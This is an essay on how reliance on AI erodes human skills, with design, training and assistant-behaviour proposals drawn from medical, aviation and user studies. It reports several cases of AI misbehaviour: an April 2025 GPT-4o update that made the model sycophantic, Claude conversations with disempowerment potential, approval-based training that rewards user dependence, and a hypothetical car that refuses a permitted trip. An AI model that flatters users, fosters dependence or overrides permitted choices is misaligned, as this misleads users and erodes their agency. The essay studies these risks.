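A system that is running normally can also meet a case unlike any it has learned from. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives the example of a targeting system that correctly identifies enemy fighters whom the law allows soldiers to attack, but misses something about the situation that makes it doubtful whether they should. Wood and Rebera think people can see such things through practical judgement, which cannot be reduced to rules. If it could, they argue, engineers would probably have built it into the systems already.

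This argument is weaker than it seems, because modern AI systems learn from examples and already do things that nobody can reduce to rules, such as recognising faces. METR's results are better evidence that people still have an advantage in some kinds of judgement, though that advantage is shrinking. It also depends on relevant experience, so a pharmacist who has set few routine doses is unlikely to do well with an unusual one.

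Even if the system handled every case well, tracing would still require someone who can answer for the system, and patients would still want reasons for their treatment. But one or two pharmacists may be enough to meet both needs, so neither is a reason for every pharmacist to keep the skill.

### Is judgement worth having for its own sake?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has a different worry, which she calls moral deskilling. As *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) summarises it, technology can take away people's chances to practise noticing what matters morally, judging wisely and taking responsibility. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on technologies such as drone swarms, adds that people can lose confidence in making moral decisions. It also notes that a swarm's display can affect what its operators care about, for example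 by highlighting heat signals or playing down uncertainty.

Suppose Ms Green used to read every letter from people claiming benefits, and learned to recognise when someone was too ashamed to mention a debt. If an AI system now reads the letters, she may lose that sensitivity. Even if the system treated claimants just as well as she did, she would have become a less perceptive person, and this might affect how she treats people outside work too.

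This possibility complicates a distinction Margondai and colleagues make between deciding what to aim for and checking whether a result is any good. People may get worse at checking without practice, but Margondai and colleagues think delegation does not obviously erode the ability to decide what to aim for. If Vallor is right that people learn what to aim for partly by deciding hard cases, delegating those cases could erode both abilities. However, the scoping review found that most work on moral deskilling is conceptual, so there is little evidence of how often it happens.

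Krook imagines an AI far more intelligent than people that always acts in their best interests, and argues that they would still lose something no benefit could make up for. He compares their position to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over a person's decisions. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 until 2021, the year she told the judge, "I just want my life back." Her father controlled her money, work and daily schedule, although she was still performing complicated shows around the world.

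The comparison with Spears's conservatorship is powerful, but it is an imperfect test of Krook's claim because a court imposed the arrangement on her, whereas people usually choose to delegate. It is also doubtful that every decision her father made was in her interests. The comparison fits best when people can no longer take back control of their decisions, which can happen when they lose a skill. Krook's claim that nothing can compensate for lost autonomy is also too strong for small losses. Mr Hall gave up control of the car for twenty minutes when he took a driverless taxi home from the pub, and he got home safely.

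Another of Krook's examples is more convincing. A driverless car refuses to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party because it is a wet Sunday night and the roads are dangerous. The owner should decide how much risk the party is worth, even though the car may well estimate the danger better. But an owner who can't drive may have no other way to get there.

### Which skills are worth keeping?

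It is sensible to decide whether a skill can be let go by first considering how much harm a wrong decision could do. A poorly chosen acne cream may waste a few weeks, while a wrong dose of a heart drug can kill someone the same day. Scale matters too, because one AI system may serve hundreds of hospitals and repeat the same mistake in all of them.

High stakes matter less if there is a good fallback. Most acne patients can wait a day for the system to come back, so their doctors could lose some skill without much harm. A patient in intensive care can't wait, but a second system or an on-call specialist might take over. The second system is useful only if the same power cut or software fault won't stop both systems, and the specialist is useful only if they have stayed in practice.

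It also matters whether anyone would notice the system's errors without the skill. A blood test can show that a dose was too high, even to a nurse who couldn't have calculated the right one. Wrongly refused loans are much harder to detect, because the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Ms Irving's judgement may be one of the few ways to find such errors, which is a reason to preserve it even though her mistakes aren't fatal.

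Some losses are easier to reverse than others. If pharmacists could relearn to set doses in two weeks, Ms King could let the skill lapse and change her mind later, as long as she didn't need the skill suddenly. If relearning took five years and the last people who could teach it had retired, she would be making the choice for her successors as well. Mental arithmetic is a safe skill to lose partly because every primary school still teaches it.

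The last question is whether the person would accept the loss on reflection, which is Christman's test. One pharmacist might gladly give up setting doses to spend more time with patients, while another might see it as central to the job. Ms King should ask them before they lose the skill, while they still know what they would be giving up. Their answers matter for their autonomy but don't determine what is safe, so she may have to make some of them keep up the skill anyway. Trainees can't judge the value of a skill they have never had, which is a reason to teach them to set doses before giving them the system, much as children learn to add before they rely on calculators.

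## How can systems and jobs be designed so that people stay competent?

If Ms King decides that her pharmacists should keep the skill of setting doses, she has to arrange their work so that they still use it. She can change which tasks they do, what the system shows them and when. Some changes maintain the pharmacists' skill, some keep them attentive, and others only make the current dose more likely to be right.

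### Separate tasks for people and AI

Buijsman and colleagues attribute much of the problem to setups where a person and an AI system work on the same task and the person mainly corrects the system. Because errors are rare and hard to spot, the person's attention fades and they make little use of their own skills. Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving people independent tasks that add to what the system does. One of their examples is breast screening, where a radiologist and an AI system can assess the same X-rays without either using the other's result.

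*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial at a Stockholm hospital where two radiologists normally read each woman's X-rays independently. The researchers added an AI system as a third reader for 55,581 women. If any of the three suspected cancer, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. The researchers could then work out what different combinations of the three readers would have found.

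| First readers | Women flagged | Women called back | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist and the AI found slightly more cancers than two radiologists did, and fewer women had to come back. Radiologists discussed the flagged cases before any women were sent for further tests, and this screened out most of the false alarms. Buijsman and colleagues instead describe flagged women as going straight to the hospital. The radiologists did their first reading independently, but in the discussion they could see the AI's scores and the areas it had marked, and had to judge them.

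The trial did not measure the radiologists' skill, and it could not have shown how pairing one radiologist with AI affects that skill, because two radiologists still read nearly every X-ray. The result for one radiologist and AI was calculated from their separate verdicts.

Using AI as the second reader would clearly reduce radiologists' practice. If the hospital's 11 radiologists had shared the reading equally, each would have read about 10,000 women's X-rays during the 14-month trial, including about 50 cases of cancer. With AI, each would have read about 5,000, including about 25 cancers. That is still plenty of practice of the right kind, because the radiologist commits to a verdict without a hint. The hospital could keep each radiologist's practice the same by employing fewer of them, but then fewer people would have the skill.

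According to Karolinska Institutet (2023), the hospital began using an AI-supported radiologist for screening in June 2023, which gave radiologists more time for patients with breast cancer. The AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists and would have led to about half as many recalls. Dembrower and colleagues point out that if the AI worked alone, doctors would never see a large share of the X-rays, which raises questions about how to train radiologists.

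Other breast screening studies also report good results with AI. In the first results from MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial with 80,033 women, radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under ordinary double reading. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that this difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but that the reading workload fell by 44%. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI in Denmark's programme, and was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without it in a German study of 463,094 women.

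These figures for screening with AI are encouraging for patients, but they don't measure how well radiologists can screen without it. The Swedish and Danish radiologists also read with the AI's help, so their results provide little evidence about having radiologists and AI read separately.

### Steering by touch

Buijsman and colleagues' other example is a car that guides the driver by touch. Changes in the accelerator's resistance and nudges from the steering wheel lead the driver towards the speed and direction the computer has calculated. The driver still has to steer. Buijsman and colleagues say that this avoids the slower reactions seen in drivers of self-driving cars, but they cite no study for the claim.

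Simulator studies give some support to automation that guides the driver through the steering wheel. In *Who's the boss?*, 11 people drove a simulated car around obstacles while sharing control with an automated system in three ways: the system guided them through the steering wheel, they switched an autopilot on or off, or a safety system took over when it predicted a crash. Guidance through the steering wheel gave the best overall results when either the driver or the automation could make mistakes.

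In *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations* (2011), de Winter and Dodou warned that constant steering guidance might weaken driving skill. They accepted that it made routine driving more accurate and less demanding. But in one simulator study it led to more collisions, because it did not steer drivers around objects in the middle of their path. A driver used to following the wheel has to notice the object and then push against the guidance.

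The concern about skill comes from research on learning movements. In one experiment, people practised moving a lever to a target they couldn't see. A physical block stopped one group at the target in 83% of practice attempts. A second group had the block in half of the early attempts and 16% of the last ones. When the researchers removed the block, both groups became less accurate, but the group that had practised with it more often did worse, and the gap was particularly large after a night's sleep.

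De Winter and Dodou therefore recommend help that comes on only when a driver makes a large error. Another experiment compared learner drivers whose seats vibrated when they strayed more than half a metre from the middle of the lane with learners whose seats vibrated when they were on course. The first group kept to the middle better, even after the vibrations had stopped. Neither experiment followed experienced drivers for years, so the danger to their skill remains a prediction.

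The same principle could apply to loans. Ms Irving could assess each application herself, and the system could alert her only if its answer was very different from hers. She would keep practising, but the bank would save little of her time.

### Warnings that an answer may be wrong

Some work can't easily be divided between a person and an AI system. For example, a programmer and an AI system often have to work on the same code. Buijsman and colleagues suggest giving people in such jobs "defeaters", which are information that gives them a reason to doubt the system's output. A defeater may be evidence that the system is unreliable in a particular case, or evidence for a different answer.

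An unusual input is a reason to doubt an AI system's reliability. When the beekeeper applies for a loan, software could compare the beekeeper's accounts with those the system learned from and warn Ms Irving that it has seen none like them. Methods for detecting such outliers already exist, and they could provide some of the warnings of failure that AI systems usually lack.

NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioid painkillers may be addicted, illustrates the other kind of defeater. Drawing on work by the philosopher Giorgia Pozzi, Buijsman and colleagues explain that it searches the patient's whole history of medicine purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. It could therefore wrongly predict addiction in someone whose dog had an operation. A second program could mark which prescriptions came from a vet, or the doctor could ask the patient and take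 the answer into account.

But a doctor also needs to be able to act on the warning. Doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises risk being labelled overprescribers, losing their licence and even being prosecuted. A doctor who knows about the dog may still refuse the painkillers, much as Dr Clark let a bad prescription stand because she had no real power to object.

Warnings also have to be selective. Suppose the bank's system gets ten of 1,000 applications wrong. If the software marks 50 as unusual and catches six of the errors, the system is wrong about roughly one marked application in eight, so Ms Irving has good reason to study them. If it marks 500 to catch nine of the errors, only about one in 56 is an error, and she may start ignoring the marks. Even when only 50 are marked, she may stop reading the other 950, which include four errors.

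Warnings mainly protect attention and the quality of the current decision. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge little evidence yet on how well defeaters work. The traffic-light ratings improved physicians' diagnoses with ChatGPT, which is promising, but the physicians still had the AI's help when the researchers scored them.

### Why explanations often fail

Buijsman and colleagues report that popular methods of explaining AI outputs have brought little or no benefit in tests, so having a system explain every answer may not help people spot bad reasoning. People given explanations were no better at rejecting wrong answers, accepting right ones or predicting what the system would do with a new case.

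Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people rarely work through each explanation, because it takes effort. Instead they judge the system's overall competence, and the mere presence of an explanation can raise their trust. This fits the dermatology experiment, in which physicians often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one. Buijsman and colleagues leave open the possibility that better kinds of explanation will help.

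In a reply to Buijsman and colleagues, Sass argued for combining explanations with measures of how uncertain the system is, and for training people to use both. In *The Role of Digital Literacy in Maintaining Autonomy in AI Decision-Support*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) welcome the training but object that the proposal places too much burden on users. Someone who doesn't understand what "70% certain" means will learn little from the figure. Even a trained user may miss a warning if there are too many, if the system is nearly always right, or if the employer rewards speed.

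They suggest instead that the system decide the cases in which it is fairly certain and pass the rest to people. This would spare people a lot of dull checking, but Ms Irving would practise only on the awkward applications. She would never see the cases in which the system was confident but wrong.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

Designers can also add friction, a deliberate obstacle that makes people think. The idea comes partly from medicine, where doctors use checklists or pause before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues tested three kinds of friction with 199 people online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the ingredient that needed replacing.

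Some participants had to choose before seeing the suggestion and could then change their minds. Others had to wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Comparison groups either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI.

When the AI was wrong, people with friction followed its suggestion about which ingredient to remove 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. They chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. But people without AI got 49% of the same questions right, so friction removed only part of the harm. Across all the questions, friction barely changed accuracy (57% against 56%), which suggests that people also made less use of the AI's good advice.

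The most effective designs were not the most popular. People tended to do better on the AI's wrong suggestions when they liked and trusted the system less. On average, they rated the versions with friction as more complex but not significantly less appealing. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which examines friction in AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and worsen performance.

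Buçinca and colleagues did not test whether friction left people any better at choosing ingredients without AI.

### Does friction build skill?

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested people without AI after the stage in which some had used it. In each experiment, participants decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. They answered three questions about each nutritional fact, such as that avocados are high in fat. They answered the first without help and the second with or without a simulated AI that was always right. They then answered the third without help, which showed whether they had learned the fact.

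In the first experiment, with 251 people, the AI gave a recommendation and an explanation. People who used it made better decisions but learned no more than people who had no AI and were told only whether they were right. In the second experiment, 268 people made their own choice before seeing the AI's. Their decisions again improved, but they did not learn.

In the third, the AI gave only the explanation. An explanation might be that avocados are a significant source of fat, and people had to work out which meal contained more fat. This time they made better decisions and also learned. The result held with 221 people and again with another 300.

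Gajos and Mamykina think people learned because they had to use the explanation to reach an answer. They mention a similar finding about navigation. People who saw only their position on a map found their way as well as people who also saw arrows showing where to turn, and they learned more about the area.

These experiments give reason to doubt that deciding first will teach people anything. But they tested whether people picked up new facts within one session, not whether experts keep an old skill. Ms Irving already knows how to assess a loan, and deciding first would at least make her do it. Whether this would preserve her skill over several years is untested.

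Penalizing requests for help is another kind of friction. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people lost 0.1 or 0.18 of a point for each request. Between the first and last tests without AI, people who never had access to help improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for those with the larger penalty and 1.32 for those with the smaller one. The pattern suggests that friction keeps people practicing, but the statistical evidence is weak. Penalties also discourage people who need help from asking for it.

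When Wu and colleagues used people's performance during the middle phase of the experiment to predict how they would do alone, they overestimated those who had used AI and underestimated those who hadn't. A bank that judges Mr Jones by his work with the system could likewise overestimate how well he would do without it.

Other tests of people after AI help have had mixed results. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), people did better with AI, but over several weeks they became less accurate on new items tested just after they used it. Karny and colleagues gave people AI help with a series of decisions, then removed it, and detected neither a loss of skill nor any learning.

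### Checks before serious actions

AI agents need a different kind of friction, because they can take hundreds of steps and people soon tire of approving each one. Mitchell and colleagues propose stopping the agent only before consequential actions and making the user verify something specific. Before deleting a customer database, for example, the agent might show which records would disappear and offer to archive them instead. It could also require the user to answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?"

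For less serious work, they suggest setting limits within which the agent can act freely, then having it present a finished batch of related changes for review. Software can check anything that doesn't require judgement. Fewer interruptions should leave people with more attention for the decisions that matter. But someone has to decide in advance which actions are serious, and a mistake in that decision could let a harmful action through. Reviewing a batch afterwards also can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

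Mitchell and colleagues propose these measures but did not test them. A check before a serious action may prevent a disaster without preserving much skill, since a person who approves two database changes a month gets very little practice at managing a database.

### Choosing a design

| Design | What it mainly protects | Main cost | Tests without help afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate first readings | Skill | People still do the whole task | None in the Stockholm trial |
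| Constant guidance by touch | Today's driving | Drivers may come to depend on it | Worse performance in a simple movement task |
| Warnings about doubtful cases | Attention | False alarms, and less care with other cases | No good evidence yet |
| Deciding before seeing advice | Today's decision, perhaps skill | Time | No learning found in one session |
| Waiting for advice or asking to see it | Today's decision | Time and inconvenience | None by Buçinca and colleagues |
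| Explanation without a recommendation | Skill and today's decision | People must reach the answer themselves | Learning found in one session |
| Charging for help | Practice | Less help for those who need it | Weak signs of a benefit |
| Checks before serious actions | Today's decision | Interruptions | None by Mitchell and colleagues |

The right choice depends partly on whether someone is learning a skill or trying to keep one. For Mr Jones, the evidence best supports giving explanations without recommendations. The system could point out that an applicant's income is seasonal and explain why that matters, then leave him to decide.

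The bank could require Ms Irving to decide some cases before she sees the system's answer. Suppose she needs 15 minutes to assess an application herself and five to check the system's answer. Assessing all 20 of the day's applications herself would take five hours, while checking the system's answers would take an hour and 40 minutes. If the software hid its answer for four applications chosen at random, she would need only 40 minutes more than if she checked all 20. Over a year of 250 working days, she would make 1,000 decisions of her own, most of them on ordinary cases.

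Her first answers would also give the bank a continuous record of how well she works unaided. The record would be imperfect, because she might put less effort into an answer she knew she could change. But if her accuracy fell, the bank would have a reason to investigate before the system failed and the bank had to depend on her.

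## How should an AI assistant behave towards a user who relies on it?

Ms Irving's bank can decide when its loan system shows her an answer. Most people who use a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude have no employer to make that choice for them, so how much of the work the assistant leaves to them depends on what they ask for and how its developer trained it.

### What developers want

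OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This requires more than obedience, because an assistant that always supplied a finished answer would respect its users' choices without making them any more able to choose.

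*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage of the Spec that also warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations they did not foresee, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". In OpenAI's example, a user might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision.

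*Claude's Constitution*, published by Anthropic (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), says reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it. This changes if they have said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude is against their interests. Claude should care about users' long-term wellbeing without being "paternalistic or dishonest". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way.

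This standard resembles Christman's test of authenticity and has a similar weakness. People who have lost a skill, or never had it, may be poor judges of what they are missing. An assistant also has to guess what someone would conclude on reflection, often from a few lines of text.

### One request from three people

Prunkl counts both loss of competence and paternalism among the risks to agency. An assistant that insisted on teaching everyone would therefore reduce the first risk while increasing the second.

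Suppose three people send an assistant the same request: "Write a program that calculates how much housing benefit each person on this list should get." Miss Lee is a student on a programming course, and the people on her list are invented. Mr Moore is a programmer who has written dozens of similar programs. Ms Green, the benefits official, will use the results to approve real payments.

The assistant should give Mr Moore the program and warn him about anything in it that might go wrong. A lesson he did not ask for would waste his time. His skill could still fade over the years without his noticing, but that is a poor reason to withhold a program he needs today. The assistant could instead offer him an occasional summary, which he could ignore, of how much of his code it had written.

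Miss Lee's program is useful only as practice. If she has mentioned the course, the assistant could ask what she has tried so far, or explain the first step and let her continue. But she might reply that she already understands this topic and has two other assignments due. The assistant could then tell her once what practice she would miss, and give her the program. Refusing would be paternalistic, since she is an adult and may be right. Her college has a better claim to restrict what the assistant does, because it set the exercise and will vouch for her competence.

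Ms Green is responsible for the payments, though she does not need to learn programming. The assistant should tell her which benefit rules the program applies and where it had to interpret them. It could also suggest that she work out a few claims by hand, including one where the claimant moved house halfway through the month. She knows the rules well enough to do this, and it would give her some practice. If she wanted to skip the check, urging her to do it would be harder to criticise as paternalistic, because the check protects the claimants more than it protects her. Her employer is still better placed than the assistant to insist on it.

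The assistant may not know which of the three it is dealing with. It could ask, or use what it knows from earlier conversations. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new Model Spec includes guidance on using past chats and memories. Without such clues, a sensible default is to supply the program and offer to explain it, since Miss Lee would miss only one exercise if the guess were wrong.

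The loss grows if Miss Lee asks for a whole program every week. Liu and colleagues write that a mentor might solve a student's first coding problem or two, but would eventually realise that the student was only learning to rely on help, and would talk to them about it. They call current AI systems short-sighted by comparison, because these systems give instant, complete answers and rarely refuse. An assistant that remembered Miss Lee's earlier requests would at least have the information a mentor uses.

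A fixed rule would handle these cases badly. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to rules, partly because they think training on a narrow rule can affect a model's wider character. They worry that a model taught always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when it isn't in the person's interest, might learn to put protecting itself above helping. A rule that it must always teach could have the same effect. But judgement is less predictable, and developers need good examples to train it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they do little to show a model how to handle difficult cases. Miss Lee's second message, saying that she already understands, would make a better example.

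### What assistants do in practice

These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, but OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to Constantin, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, describes significant gaps. One of its examples is an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

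*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study partly by Anthropic's own researchers, used an automated method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It looked for "disempowerment potential", defined as a risk that the conversation would lead someone to believe something false, make value judgements that were not authentically their own, or act against their values. In one pattern, Claude wrote an entire personal message, for example to a partner, and the user appeared to send it word for word.

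Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but they were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If one in 2,000 conversations were severe, a service handling 100 million conversations a day would still have 50,000 severe cases daily.

Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. But ratings were lower than usual where users seemed to have acted on value judgements or plans that were not their own. Users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably, perhaps because they had not discovered that the beliefs were false.

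The study could measure only a risk, because the researchers could not follow people after they closed the chat. It did not test anyone's skill, and its three categories mostly concern what Prunkl calls authenticity, whereas Miss Lee could lose competence in a conversation that contained nothing false and respected all her values. The study therefore can't show how often Claude weakens skills. Its finding about ratings is still relevant because it suggests that people can like a conversation that is bad for them.

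### How training on approval could reward dependence

Developers often train models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Suppose an assistant gives some students a complete program and others a hint. Most are in a hurry, so they give the complete program a thumbs up and the hint a thumbs down. If the developer trains the model on these ratings, it will give fewer hints. Three weeks later, some of the students fail a test they have to take without AI, but the developer never learns about it.

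Several findings make this plausible. The Turkish pupils overestimated what the plain chatbot had taught them, and people in the meal-planning experiment tended to do better with the designs they liked less. After OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, it acknowledged that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to the sycophancy.

None of this proves that training on approval has made people less competent. Developers also use other training signals, and Anthropic says that its constitution plays a crucial role in training Claude. People can also approve of a response because it is useful to them, and Mr Moore would be right to prefer the finished program.

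Judging an assistant by how often people return to it carries a similar danger. Someone who can no longer write a program alone has to come back whenever they need one, so the assistant would score better as its users lost skill.

### Study modes

One response is to build an assistant that holds back answers from people who want to learn. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Designing Against Deskilling* that ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode all emphasise guiding questions. The tutor in the Turkish maths experiment worked similarly, but it also had input from teachers, so its results are only indirect evidence for a general study mode.

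Maier and colleagues point to research showing that a study mode that withholds answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system. People can also get round the restriction if an unrestricted assistant is available. A study mode may therefore work best for people who already want to do the work themselves.

### Feedback on how people use AI

Maier and colleagues tested a different approach, in which people could still get any answer they asked for but received feedback on how they were using the assistant. In August 2026, they had 704 adults in the UK practise ten fraction problems online and then take a six-question test without AI. Some practised without an assistant, and the others had one that explained how to approach a problem by default and gave the full answer only if they explicitly asked.

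After each practice problem, some participants saw a short message that described how they had just used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding in later problems. A chart also showed where their work fell on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The message did not tell them how much help to ask for next time.

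Some participants instead earned points for each correct answer: ten if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer. The points were not worth any money. Another group had both the feedback and the points.

| Group | Practice problems where people asked for the full answer | Test score without AI |
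|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback reduced requests for full answers and improved test scores, compared with AI use without feedback. The evidence for both effects is fairly weak. Both were statistically significant in one-sided tests planned in advance, but the 95% confidence interval only just reached "no effect" for requests and included it for test scores.

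People who had feedback without points scored two percentage points higher than those without AI, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Maier and colleagues describe the two groups' scores as close, and do not claim that feedback made people better than ordinary practice would have. The feedback also had little harm to prevent, because people with AI alone did not do significantly worse than people without it. This may be because having to ask for a full answer was itself a small obstacle. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever asked for one, whereas most people with AI in Liu and colleagues' second experiment used it mainly to get full answers.

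The feedback seems to have worked by interrupting a habit. About as many people asked for at least one full answer with feedback as with AI alone. But after taking one answer, people with feedback asked for the next one 56% of the time, compared with 70% for those without it. Feedback did not measurably improve people's ability to predict their own test scores, so it may have changed their behavior without giving them a more accurate view of their skill.

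This approach suits Miss Lee because it leaves the choice to her. It might also suit Mr Moore if the messages came once a month instead of after every task. But the experiment was a single session on fractions, so it can't show whether experts would keep reading such messages or whether the messages would protect a skill for years.

### What developers could measure instead

The points system shows why developers should not simply reward people for using AI less. It reduced requests for help overall, but it did not significantly reduce requests for full answers, and test scores did not improve. An assistant trained to discourage questions might similarly deter people from asking for the explanations that help them learn.

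When users want to learn, how well they perform without the assistant is a better measure of it than their ratings. A developer could randomly give consenting students one of two versions of an assistant, then test them all without it a few weeks later. Suppose 90% of students liked the first version and 80% liked the second, but those who used the first solved 60% of the test problems and those who used the second solved 70%. Ratings alone would favour the first version, although students learned more with the second.

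Mr Moore wants finished code. An AI developer could ask him a month later whether he is still happy with how much he delegated. His answer would be closer to his considered view than a rating given seconds after the assistant's response. But he might not know that his skill had declined, so the question would be more useful if he first tried a short task without AI.

For Ms Green's case, a developer needs a third measure, the number of the program's mistakes she finds before any money goes out. The developer could plant errors in practice cases and compare how many of these errors officials catch with different versions of the assistant.

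All these measures are slower and more expensive than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a company competing for users may hesitate to choose the less popular version. Colleges and public agencies have more reason to care about the results and could ask to see them before buying an assistant.

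## What training and workplace rules keep people able to take over?

Ms King's pharmacists need to be able to set doses when their system goes down. Airlines have faced a similar problem for decades, because pilots must be able to take over from an autopilot that does most of the flying.

### How airlines keep pilots in practice

In the United States, airlines combine compulsory training with voluntary practice. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *Flightpath Management* (2022) lists manoeuvres that airline pilots must train to fly by hand. They include recovering from a stall, taking off with a failed engine, and flying without reliable airspeed readings. The crew of Air France Flight 447 had not trained for unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

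On ordinary flights, pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing. The FAA encourages but does not require airlines to let pilots sometimes fly the whole departure and arrival by hand, and perhaps the entire flight. Pilots can also practise with different aids switched off, such as the automatic throttle or the display that shows them how to steer. The captain decides when this is safe, considering the weather, the traffic and how tired the crew is.

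The FAA warns against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. This is sensible, since a quota could push pilots to fly by hand in poor conditions. The warning also suggests that the FAA did not know how much practice is enough.

Pilots may know the standard test exercises so well that passing them proves little. The FAA therefore recommends unexpected exercises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without a steering display, automatic throttle or guidance from air traffic control. The agency also reports that pilots' manual flying errors in abnormal situations often involve weak cognitive skills. This fits the simulator study in which Boeing 747 pilots kept their hand-eye skills better than their ability to navigate. Training should therefore make pilots work out what is happening as well as move the controls.

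There is less evidence than one might expect that these measures preserve skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) observes that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged practice without measuring it. Rules for nuclear reactors go further by requiring both practice and periodic tests.

### What carries over to other work?

Medicine could copy pilots' repeated simulator sessions. *Simulation training in radiation oncology* contrasts this continuing training with the one-off training in its own field, and points out that staff can repeat a simulation at any time without disrupting the clinic.

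Studies of emergency doctors suggest how often to repeat training. In *Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills*, doctors performed best within six months of a simulation course and less well after that. The study suggests repeating the course every two years. *Skill Proficiency is Predicted by Intubation Frequency of Emergency Medicine Attending Physicians* found that doctors who put breathing tubes into patients more often were better at it, whereas those with more years of experience were, if anything, slightly worse. Poor performers improved greatly after the department sent them on a refresher course. Some of that improvement may have been luck, because people who do unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next even without training. Both studies concern physical procedures, so their intervals may not suit dosing.

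Practising on real cases raises an ethical problem because it can put other people at risk. A pilot who flies by hand on a clear day adds little risk, and a second pilot is ready to take over. But if a pharmacist sets a dose alone when the system would make fewer mistakes, the patient bears the risk. Ms King can avoid this by having the pharmacist choose a dose first, then showing them the system's answer before the patient receives the drug.

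Ms Irving could practise on old loan applications, though she can't learn from them which refusals were mistakes. Programmers can practise more easily, because they can write a minor internal tool unaided or look for faults in a copy of the code. This takes time, but no customer gets a worse product.

### Regular work without the system

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee AI regularly do the underlying task without it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) similarly recommends alternating between assisted and unassisted work, with tasks that get harder over time. It also stresses feedback, since a pharmacist who never learns which doses were wrong may keep making the same mistake. Neither paper tested these recommendations.

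The colonoscopy studies come closest to testing whether alternating between working with and without AI preserves skill. The Polish and Japanese endoscopists all did both, but only the Polish group's unaided detection rate fell. Working without AI some of the time therefore does not always prevent a decline, although the endoscopists were doing ordinary colonoscopies rather than planned practice with feedback.

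In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggest that software that assigns work should occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise give to AI, to maintain people's skills. They accept that this makes the work slightly less efficient. They also suggest requiring experts to explain their judgements or list what might go wrong.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that the system track each junior employee's progress and choose tasks just beyond what that person can already do. Mr Jones might start by assessing salaried applicants with a template, then move on to seasonal workers and work without one. The idea is attractive, but the paper only proposes it. For experienced staff, the system could choose cases at random so that they still handle ordinary ones.

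### Rotation

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between different tasks, and between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They also recommend enforced breaks and sharing long periods of oversight among several people. They did not test any of these measures.

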